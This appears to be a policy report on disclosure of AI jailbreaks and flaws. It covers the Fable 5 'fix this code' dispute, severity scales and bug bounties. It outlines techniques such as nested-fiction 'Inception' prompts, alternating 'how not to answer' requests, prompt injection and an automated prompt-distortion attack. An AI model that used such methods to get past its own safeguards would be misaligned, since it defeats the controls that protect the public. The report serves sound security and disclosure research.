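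The team found the flaw on July 11 and told OpenAI on August 30. It then waited 90 days before publishing in late November. It also shared its findings with the developers of the other models it had studied, although the ChatGPT attack did not work on any other commercial model it tried. The case was relatively easy because only one supplier needed time to repair the flaw.

The embargo kept the explanation of the attack secret, but the method was already public. In early August, before OpenAI had heard from the team, several other researchers came across the same trick, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. They didn't realize that the strange output was training data. For almost four months, an attacker who had read the posts and understood them could have used the method.

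### Flaws shared by several developers

Two-party disclosure works badly when the weakness lies in how models in general follow instructions. According to Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, the company reported prompt injection to OpenAI on May 3, 2022, before the attack had that name. OpenAI had no quick fix for its GPT-3 model, and the flaw was still there months later when other researchers found it and the news spread on Twitter. This is Preamble's own account, and the company has an interest in having been first. If the account is right, OpenAI was privately told about a problem that affected everyone building on language models, and the rest learned of it from social media.

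Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that houses CERT/CC, sees the same pattern in later reports. She says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that finders often report an AI flaw to a single vendor without checking whether others "share the same structural weakness". A coordinator can look for the flaw across suppliers, which one finder usually can't do.

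CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure of two similar jailbreaks in April 2025 and published a Vulnerability Note on them. In the first, called Inception, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then sets another inside it, where the model acts as if it had no safeguards. In the second, the user asks how the model should *not* answer a request, then alternates between that and ordinary questions. Almost the same wording worked on services from several competing developers, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek. The note briefly describes each technique and links to the developers' statements. It gives no success rates, and its only information on fixes is that developers may have changed their services. Another company could learn from it that the techniques exist and work across developers' services, but not whether anyone had found a working defense.

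The Inception note also shows that a flaw can get a public advisory without fitting the CVE Program's idea of a vulnerability. Cattell and Ghosh mention an earlier case, in which a method for bypassing Cylance's malware detector received a Vulnerability Note but no CVE number. CERT/CC can therefore coordinate disclosure of the jailbreaks that OpenAI's numbering policy excludes.

Few AI researchers seem to use this route, though. Longpre and colleagues found that many didn't know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Outsiders also have little evidence of how well coordination works. In the Federal News Network interview *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, CERT's director said every AI vulnerability reported to the center by then was under embargo.

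### When telling other suppliers lowers harm

Suppose a finder has told one developer about a jailbreak and is deciding whether to tell the others, whose models are probably vulnerable to it too. Telling them lets them start working on a fix, but each additional recipient might leak the method. A simple model shows what the decision depends on.

Assume that attackers discover the flaw on their own at a constant rate of λ per month, and that it stays open for M months. The chance that they have found it by month t is 1 − e^(−λt). Adding this up over the whole period gives the expected number of months in which attackers can exploit the flaw:

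M − (1 − e^(−λM))/λ

If λ is 0.05, the chance of discovery is roughly 5% each month and 45% over a year. If the finder stays silent and the other developers leave the flaw open for 12 months, the expected exploitation is about 3.0 months. If the finder tells them, they fix the flaw in 2 months, and there is a 0.2 probability that the method leaks immediately, the expected exploitation falls to about 0.5 months. But if they can't fix it for 12 months, sharing with the same risk of a leak raises the expected exploitation from 3.0 months to about 4.8. The table repeats the calculation for lower and higher discovery rates. All the numbers are illustrative.

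| Expected months of exploitation | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, flaw open for 12 months | 0.35 | 2.98 | 10.00 |
| Sharing, fix after 2 months | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Sharing, no fix for 12 months | 2.68 | 4.78 | 10.40 |

The speed of the fix matters most. In the middle column, sharing does less harm than silence if the fix arrives within about eight and a half months. If it arrives in two months, sharing would be better than silence even if a leak were certain, because attackers would have two months instead of an expected three. When attackers rarely find such flaws themselves (the left column), silence does slightly better than sharing, even with a quick fix. When they find them quickly (the right column), silence protects almost nobody, and a leak adds little damage.

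The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking, telling eleven of them creates a total risk of about 20%. This is a reason to tell only companies that can do something about the flaw, and a reason against the widest version of the group CERT/CC would tell early.

In the model, a flaw is either open or fixed, but most repairs to AI models only lower the attack's success rate. A month of exploitation by one curious user also counts the same as a month of exploitation by a criminal group. The model leaves out later leaks, what attackers learn from the repair or the final publication, and the exposure of the client whose test produced the finding. It also leaves out a further benefit of sharing, which is that a developer that hears about one jailbreak may discover related ones.

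### Rediscovery before and after AI

Two 2017 studies estimated how often separate people find the same software flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart) examined about 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders discover around 5.7% of such a stockpile each year, which is close to the left column of the table. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris) used records of over 4,300 vulnerabilities, many of them in web browsers, and estimated 15 to 20% a year. At those rates, sharing a finding is clearly better than keeping it secret for a year if sharing leads to a fix in two months. Both figures count discovery by anyone, so the rate for attackers alone should be lower.

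Publication also pushes suppliers to release patches sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) studied vulnerabilities from CERT/CC and another public source, and found that once a flaw was public, a supplier was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But immediate publication can still give attackers more time to use the method. If it cut a 12-month wait for a fix to about five months, attackers would have the method for all five, compared with about three months under silence at the middle rate. An embargo with a fixed end is an attempt to keep some of the pressure on suppliers without giving attackers the method at the start.

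AI tools may have made rediscovery much faster. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) started a debate about this in April 2026 on oss-security, a mailing list for open-source maintainers. Stanley's projects were receiving a large number of reports from researchers who used language models to look for flaws. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find the same flaws, and to stop handling such reports under embargo.

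The best evidence for this comes from Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat. Lang said that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws to Red Hat while the first report was still under embargo, but gave no numbers, so the share of duplicates is unknown. Bachmeyer (2026) concluded that maintainers should fix these flaws in public, because secrecy slows their work and another user of the same tool may be an attacker. In the same thread, Alan Coopersmith listed maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several widely used DNS servers who seemed to agree.

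Dahlman (2026) disagreed, arguing that a flaw someone finds by running a small free model on a home computer is likely to turn up again soon, but one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find is not. Dahlman also argued that AI speeds up the reporting of flaws more than their repair. If maintainers gave up embargoes, they would have to treat every report as an emergency, and the constant interruptions would delay the fixes. Another participant, posting for a company that sells AI services, objected that public reports add time pressure and help attackers. Bachmeyer and Dahlman disagreed about whether secrecy lengthens or shortens the time it takes to produce a fix, and neither offered measurements.

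Dahlman's distinction was drawn in a debate about ordinary software, but it carries over well to red-team findings. If an automated attacker produced a jailbreak in an hour using a model that anyone can download, other developers should hear about it quickly, because attackers may well have it already. A jailbreak that took a skilled person several weeks can stay under embargo longer. Findings rarely record how much effort the discovery took, but including this would help recipients estimate λ and would not harm the client.

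### Fixes that spread quickly and fixes that don't exist

The case for sharing depends on a fix arriving, and AI may differ most from software in this respect. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. Software security favors disclosure partly because a patch usually exists and suppliers can distribute it easily. Many harmful uses of AI have no such patch. For example, no update can stop people from believing convincing fake voices. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers shouldn't simply adopt the disclosure norms of computer security.

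Their argument was about AI research in general, and it applies to some red-team findings more than others. A developer with a working filter for a hosted model can deploy it to every customer at once, which is faster than almost any software patch. It is harder to build a filter that works and, for open-weight models, to get it to people who already have a copy. Cattell and Ghosh warn that some design failures may be unsolvable with current technology.

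When no complete fix is coming, customers need the warning more than the supplier does. CSET's *Securing AI* argues that disclosures about machine learning should be aimed more at users and should include working exploits more often. Machine-learning systems tend to be tailored to their users, it says, so a company often can't tell whether it is vulnerable without trying the attack. That is a good reason to give such companies the exact prompts privately, but a much weaker reason to publish them.

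### Revealing only part of a finding

Finders can announce that a flaw exists before they publish its details. In July 2025 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, began a trial of early public notices. About a week after reporting a flaw, it announces the supplier, the product, the date of the report and the date its 90-day deadline expires. It publishes no technical details at this stage. One purpose is to alert downstream companies, which often learn of a flaw only after the original supplier has fixed it and then need more time to update their own products.

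A notice of this kind gives attackers a hint about where to look, but for an AI assistant the hint is probably of little use, because attackers already assume that assistants are vulnerable to prompt injection. The notice would help the bank, which could restrict its assistant's access to customer records before the developer had finished a repair. The notice should name the model's developer but not the client, and the reporting date may need to be approximate if outsiders could connect the exact date to a known test.

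A finder can reveal even less by publishing a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. Anyone with the document can calculate the same string, but nobody can practically recover the document from the string or write a different document that produces it. The finder writes up the flaw, publishes the hash of the write-up, and keeps the write-up private until the embargo ends. The finder then releases it, and others check that it matches the hash. This proves that the finder had the write-up when the hash was published, and can settle a dispute over who found the flaw first or how long a supplier knew about it.

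If a hashed document is short and predictable, an outsider can hash many likely versions until one matches, which might reveal a client's name. Adding a long random string to the document before hashing prevents this. A dishonest finder could also publish hashes of many speculative claims and later reveal only the one that came true. Although a hash shows when someone wrote a finding down, it doesn't show that the attack worked.

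### Weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI recently used partial disclosure for a problem much larger than a jailbreak. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly on December 5 that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. AI found these flaws in other systems, but they raise the same question as flaws in AI about what to publish when a repair will take a long time. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so suppliers can't patch them. Organizations have to move to the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and don't share the problem.

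The two companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The public knows that the weaknesses exist but pose no immediate threat, and knows what to replace. The companies will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*) and have restricted access to the research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Both now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

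This fits the bottom row of the table, where sharing a method that nobody can yet defend against does more harm than silence. The companies could avoid most of that harm because defenders don't need to know the attack. A bank can change its algorithms without understanding what is wrong with the old ones. Withholding the method only delays attackers, as the companies imply in their statement by noting that American labs are not the only ones doing such research.

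Anthropic had acted differently in July, when no systems in use were at risk. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES.

Unlike companies with outdated cryptography, companies exposed to prompt injection have no replacement standard to move to, but they can still limit what an assistant can read and send. An early warning that names the kind of access an attack exploits would be enough for that, and it could omit the prompt and the client's identity.

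## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

People who know about a flaw can agree on an embargo more easily when they all think it is about equally serious. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed sharply about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found in Claude Fable 5, and users lost access to the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic then drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks so that companies and governments could at least discuss them in the same terms.

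### From release to suspension and back

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, in *‘Fix this code,’* that the finding reached the Trump administration partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon had closer ties to Anthropic than an ordinary outside finder would, because it is a Glasswing partner and sells access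 to Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

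The parties didn't all have the same evidence during the dispute.

| Who | Evidence | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | The prompts, the vulnerabilities found and one exploit demonstration | Before June 12 |
| US government | Amazon's finding; how much of the written report it had is unclear | Before June 12 |
| Anthropic | Verbal evidence from the government, a demonstration of the technique, and a report that it believed was the basis for the order | By June 12 |
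| Katie Moussouris, an outside expert | The Amazon report, which Anthropic asked her to review | By June 15 |
| The public | Other people's descriptions of the report | From June 12 |

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, that the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic had by then reviewed a written report, but the government had not confirmed that this report was the reason for the order.

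### What remains in dispute

The administration described the flaw as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That description is a reason to take the report seriously, but it doesn't show how dangerous the jailbreak was. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access, and the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

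Anthropic called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak that amounted to giving the model a particular program's code and asking it to fix the flaws. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a new model.

Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and helped found bug bounty programs, largely supported Anthropic. She summarized the technique as "fix this code" and judged that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. She said she was the only outside expert to have read the report and denied that any jailbreak had occurred, according to Techzine. More than a hundred security experts called for an end to the controls. Moussouris and others also wrote to the Secretary of Commerce,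 asking the department to re-examine its analysis. Her experience, including work at Microsoft and two government advisory roles, gives her reading weight, but Anthropic chose her as the reviewer, and most of the other signatories hadn't seen the report.

People familiar with Amazon's concerns emphasized a different point in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They said the worry was that Fable would write "proofs of concept", code that demonstrates an attack. Security teams use such code to confirm and repair flaws, and attackers can build on it. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of known, minor vulnerabilities. In its June 30 post, it acknowledged the exploit demonstration but still described the whole finding as routine defensive work.

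That description is hard to reconcile with the list of permitted and blocked uses that Anthropic published in early July. The list puts exploit development in a category that Fable 5 should block, and Anthropic says separately that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A short demonstration for one simple flaw is a mild example of exploit development, but Amazon could reasonably call it a bypass.

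The number of findings is also unclear. CNAS refers to reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, while Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. Separately, a well-known jailbreaker publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its release, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Some people doubted that the order was about security at all. Senator Mark Warner pointed to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic and its readiness to weaken other export controls, CyberScoop reported. Outsiders can't settle most of these questions without the Amazon report.

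### The same tasks on weaker models

Anthropic's main evidence came from giving the tasks in the Amazon report to other models. Many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it. The weakest of them was probably Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic had also said on June 12 that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass, so an attacker did not need to jailbreak Fable 5 for these tasks.

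If the results are right, they show that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because asking a model to fix a program also means asking it to find the flaws, and a stronger model may find flaws that a weaker one would miss. The government could therefore have accepted all of Anthropic's results and still worried about what the same request would produce on harder code. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it didn't publish the tasks, the number of attempts or the success rates.

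Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and can block them. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic attributes only the general judgment to CAISI.

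The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no rate for these false alarms, but even a low rate can block far more harmless requests than attacks, because so few requests are attacks. If 100 of a million coding requests used the technique, and the classifier blocked 99 of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would block about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each attack it stopped. These numbers are invented, but most coding assistants would face a similar imbalance.

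When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The fix therefore did little about the report's examples, but it could matter a great deal if the technique also worked on flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

Anthropic had expected some bypasses of this kind. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates what it calls a safety margin. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it only unlocks requests within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous behavior, is more serious, and a universal jailbreak is the most serious. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor. It made the margin unusually wide for Fable 5, which protects against misuse but also means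 testers will find many bypasses of little practical importance. Unless reports distinguish these from serious ones, recipients will waste time on them or learn to ignore all reports.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic is trying to make that distinction with its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It worked on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and modeled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which was used to score EchoLeak at 9.3 and 7.5. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

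| Axis | Reasons for a high score | Reasons for a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output greatly speeds up even expert attackers | Common tools or weaker models give the same result |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | One prompt works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
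| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization both involve skill, the first in hacking and the second in using language models. A jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if the model mixes good answers with bad ones and only an expert could tell them apart. A jailbreak that is very hard to operate could still give an expert attacker a great deal of help.

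The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Its examples, described in Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026), include a public prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) and a textbook attack on a database (CJS-0).

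Two rules can override the total. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others.

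The zero-gain rule would probably have decided the Amazon case. A request to fix some code is about as easy to use and discover as a jailbreak can be, so it would score near the top on both axes. But if weaker models can do the same work, the capability gain is zero and so is the level. If an assessor put the gain slightly above zero, the high scores for ease and discoverability would count in full. Anthropic and the government disagreed about capability gain, and even a small disagreement there could move a finding up several levels.

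Publishing a difficult technique that had been kept secret raises its discoverability score to the maximum, even though the jailbreak itself hasn't changed. This is sensible as a measure of immediate danger, but a score given during an embargo understates what the score would be after a leak. Someone deciding how widely to share a finding should therefore calculate both scores.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

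To illustrate capability gain, Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the Log4Shell vulnerability at different times. Log4Shell is a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, and became public in December 2021.

In two of the three examples, the jailbreak works in December 2021 and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the capability gain is large. If the technique could find only this one vulnerability, its breadth would be zero, which would lower the total. The assessor could still raise the final level, because Anthropic counts an unknown critical flaw in such common software as a reason to do so.

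In the third example, a present-day model finds Log4Shell after the same kind of jailbreak. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three examples, but the attacker has better alternatives in the last.

A strong argument for this approach is that developers who ignored what other tools can do would block a great deal of ordinary security work without making attacks any harder. Anthropic has since relaxed its own rules in this direction. Fable 5.1 has similar safeguards to Fable 5 but, according to its system card, allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so much of what Amazon reported in June would no longer count as a bypass.

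The baseline rises whenever any developer releases a more capable model or one with weaker safeguards. Suppose three companies each have a model that can help with the same serious attack once jailbroken. Each company could say that its own jailbreak adds little because attackers could use the other two models. All three jailbreaks might then score near zero even though the attack had become easy for anyone. The draft measures gain against widely available tools and models, but leaves unclear whether these include other companies' models after a jailbreak.

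FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, measured what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks. If jailbroken models count toward the baseline, the weak safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could lower the severity rating of jailbreaks in other models. It would be better to count only what models do without a bypass, as Anthropic did in its June 12 comparison, and to record separately whether jailbroken rivals can do the same.

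The date of an assessment should also appear next to its level. A finding rated CJS-3 in January might be CJS-1 by December, and a company that receives the finding late can't tell which level applies unless it knows what the assessor compared the model with.

### Developers as their own graders

Under the draft, the company that receives a jailbreak report will often also score it. That company has an interest in a low score, especially if a high one might lead to another export ban. The rule against lowering a level helps less than it seems to, because it applies only after someone has chosen the four axis scores.

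This already affects established testers. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and set their own schedules for repairs. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many of these companies, so researchers without its contacts probably have a harder time.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies under assessment will lack credibility, and favors moving it to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. OWASP is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System that also covers poisoned data and misbehaving agents. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project, but the objection doesn't depend on which alternative is best.

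Self-grading doesn't always produce low scores. For example, Microsoft scored EchoLeak higher than government analysts did. Customers could see both scores and the reasons for the difference, but the CJS draft includes no independent second score. FAR.AI's leaderboard and CAISI's tests are good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are strong in general, but they don't measure the severity of the jailbreak Amazon found.

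Resilient Cyber's other main criticism is that jailbreak scores, like CVSS scores, don't show how urgent a flaw is for a particular company. The same jailbreak technique can do much less damage when used on a customer-service chatbot than on an agent that controls a company's servers. Many organizations used CVSS scores to decide what to repair first, despite this limitation. The US government has now replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a method that considers more than severity.

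For other developers, the most important omission is whether a jailbreak transfers to other models. Breadth on the CJS scale is the number of attack tasks a technique unlocks on one model, not the number of models it works on. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the bug bounty program 0DIN, describes a scale from 0 to 10 that counts affected models and suppliers, so a jailbreak that works on ten models scores higher than one that works on a single model. An assessor could include this count with a CJS score without changing the four axes.

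### A standing process in government

CNAS published its proposal on June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Like Anthropic's, the proposal has four axes, but the two sets only partly overlap.

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields | Breadth |
| Depth | Whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation, or extended work by an agent | None |
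| Unlocks | How harmful the output is, and whether people could get it elsewhere | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Discoverability, with some of ease of weaponization |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that yields one forbidden answer is less worrying than one that keeps an agent working on an attack for hours. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, but needed days to extend it to longer agent tasks. Universality is also broader than the CJS scale's measure of breadth, because that scale covers only hacking and a single jailbreak may also unlock help with biological weapons.

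Diffusion separates publishing a general technique from publishing an exact prompt. The two can differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker, as the seven-part table for red-team findings suggested. Anthropic's draft treats a public technique as fully discoverable even if nobody has published a working prompt, although the work still needed to write one should lower the technique's score for ease of weaponization.

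CNAS proposes no formula for combining its axes. Its main recommendation is a permanent process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), with these steps:

1. Take in reports of new jailbreaks.
2. Reproduce each attack and try variants of it.
3. Test it on models from across the industry.
4. Assess its severity on the four axes.
5. Coordinate the sharing of information within the government.
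6. Authorize public disclosure in a way that limits the security risk.

The government would then choose a response to match, from asking for a fix to cutting off public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defenses, which would be worthwhile if developers couldn't fix the jailbreak quickly.

Government testers could have addressed much of the June dispute by reproducing the Amazon technique and testing other models. They could have tried the technique on harder code, run their own comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models, and told Anthropic exactly what they had found. They could also have looked for the same weakness in other companies' models. A government assessment wouldn't satisfy people who, like Warner, suspect political motives, but it would give them something specific to challenge.

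The proposal provides for sharing within the government but doesn't specify when other developers would get details of the attack, or whether an independent researcher would need permission to publish.

CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA to meet developers every month, because the balance between attack and defense can change quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of red teaming had produced no universal jailbreak of its defenses. In February the UK institute published an automated attack that distorts harmful prompts until some get past a model's safeguards. The method then gradually removes the distortion, using the share of prompts that succeed to improve the attack. By April the institute had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours. A severity assessment based on January's estimate of the skill required would have been out of date by spring.

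Anthropic has voluntarily accepted parts of this approach, promising to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for independent testing, and join the vulnerability clearinghouse created by a June executive order. These promises concern the government and don't commit Anthropic to warn other developers whose models might have the same flaw.

### Reporting jailbreaks after June

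When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it also launched a program on HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports from security researchers. Researchers can submit potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for Anthropic to review. The program gives outsiders a standing way to report them, unlike the closed bounties that some developers run for invited testers. Gleave says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks, so someone who finds a technique that also works on other companies' models may have no comparable way to report it to them.

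Anthropic's list of uses helps researchers judge what is worth submitting. Prohibited uses include ransomware, other malware and data theft. Anthropic classes penetration testing (authorized attacks on a client's systems) and exploit development as high-risk, and Fable 5 should block them until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk, and debugging is harmless. A prompt that gets Fable 5 to debug a program despite a false alarm is therefore of little interest. Prompts that make it reveal its standing instructions are out of scope because Anthropic publishes those instructions itself.

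The company said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. It gave no deadline for confirming severity or for fixing less serious jailbreaks.

Neither the new program nor the new classifier satisfied critics who thought the safeguards were already too strict. In July Moussouris published a post titled *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. A tester who uses Fable 5 to find a real flaw may still have to switch to another model to demonstrate it.

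In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, in the style of CVSS. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), it grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. Broader backing makes it less likely that each developer will invent its own scale, but the companies being assessed would still own this one.

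### Sharing a score without the attack

A developer that discovers a serious jailbreak of its own model could warn its competitors even if it isn't ready to give them a working attack. It could send the CJS level, the four axis scores, the date, the model and version, and the kind of task the jailbreak unlocks. None of this would let a recipient repeat the attack, and it need not identify the client or tester behind the finding.

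The axis scores are more useful than the level alone. A jailbreak with a large capability gain but low discoverability gives the recipients some time to negotiate an embargo and receive the details securely. If a jailbreak with the same gain is easy to discover, attackers may already have it, and the recipients should ask for the prompts at once. A government office could use the same scores to decide whether a report justifies a call to the developer that evening or can wait for a routine meeting.

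A recipient can't learn from a score whether its own model is vulnerable, and it can't check the score if it doubts the sender. In June, Anthropic and the government would probably have sent each other very different scores for capability gain. They would have seen where they disagreed, but someone would still have had to run the technique to find out who was right. CAISI or another trusted tester could do this and share only the result. The scale also covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking, so the invented bank couldn't use it to score the email that leaked its customers' balances.

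The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the model as well as the technique. A technique that transfers between models might unlock nothing new on a small model and something dangerous on a much stronger one. The small model's developer would correctly record CJS-0 and, under the zero-gain rule, stop before scoring the technique's breadth or ease of use. The stronger model's developer would most want those scores, so assessors should fill in all four axes even when the level is zero.

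## Jailbreak bounties and their non-disclosure agreements

Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 to Anthropic without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can also tell other affected developers. For biological and chemical weapons jailbreaks, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI pay selected researchers, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that forbids them to reveal what they find. An NDA can keep a dangerous jailbreak from spreading, but it may also keep the finder from warning another developer whose model has the same flaw.

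### Who can enter and what they can earn

OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to make the model answer ten biological and chemical safety questions with a single prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, kept that prize but cut the test to five questions and limited it to the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private program for GPT-5.6 and later models and doubled the reward.

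Anthropic's maximum reward has risen too. Its *Model safety bug bounty* set the maximum at $15,000 in 2024. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) raised that to $25,000 for a short test of unreleased safeguards. Participants then moved to an ongoing program. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more recent maximum of $35,000.

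| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enter | Vetted applicants and invited testers | Vetted applicants and invited testers |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Task | Get answers to every question in a fixed biosafety test | Get detailed answers to a fixed set of harmful biological questions |
| What the NDA covers | All prompts, outputs, findings and communications | All jailbreaks, including fixed ones, unless Anthropic consents |

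Both companies grade the submissions themselves. OpenAI's April rules required one prompt that worked in a new chat, produced answers to all five questions and didn't set off the company's moderation system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar test in an earlier bounty. The 183 participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and only detailed answers to all ten counted as a universal jailbreak.

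Fixed questions make submissions easy to compare. But under OpenAI's rules, someone who gets the model to answer four of the five questions can receive only a smaller award, at the company's discretion, even though four answers might be enough for an attacker.

Jailbreak bounties are small compared with those for ordinary security flaws. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding in its security program (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

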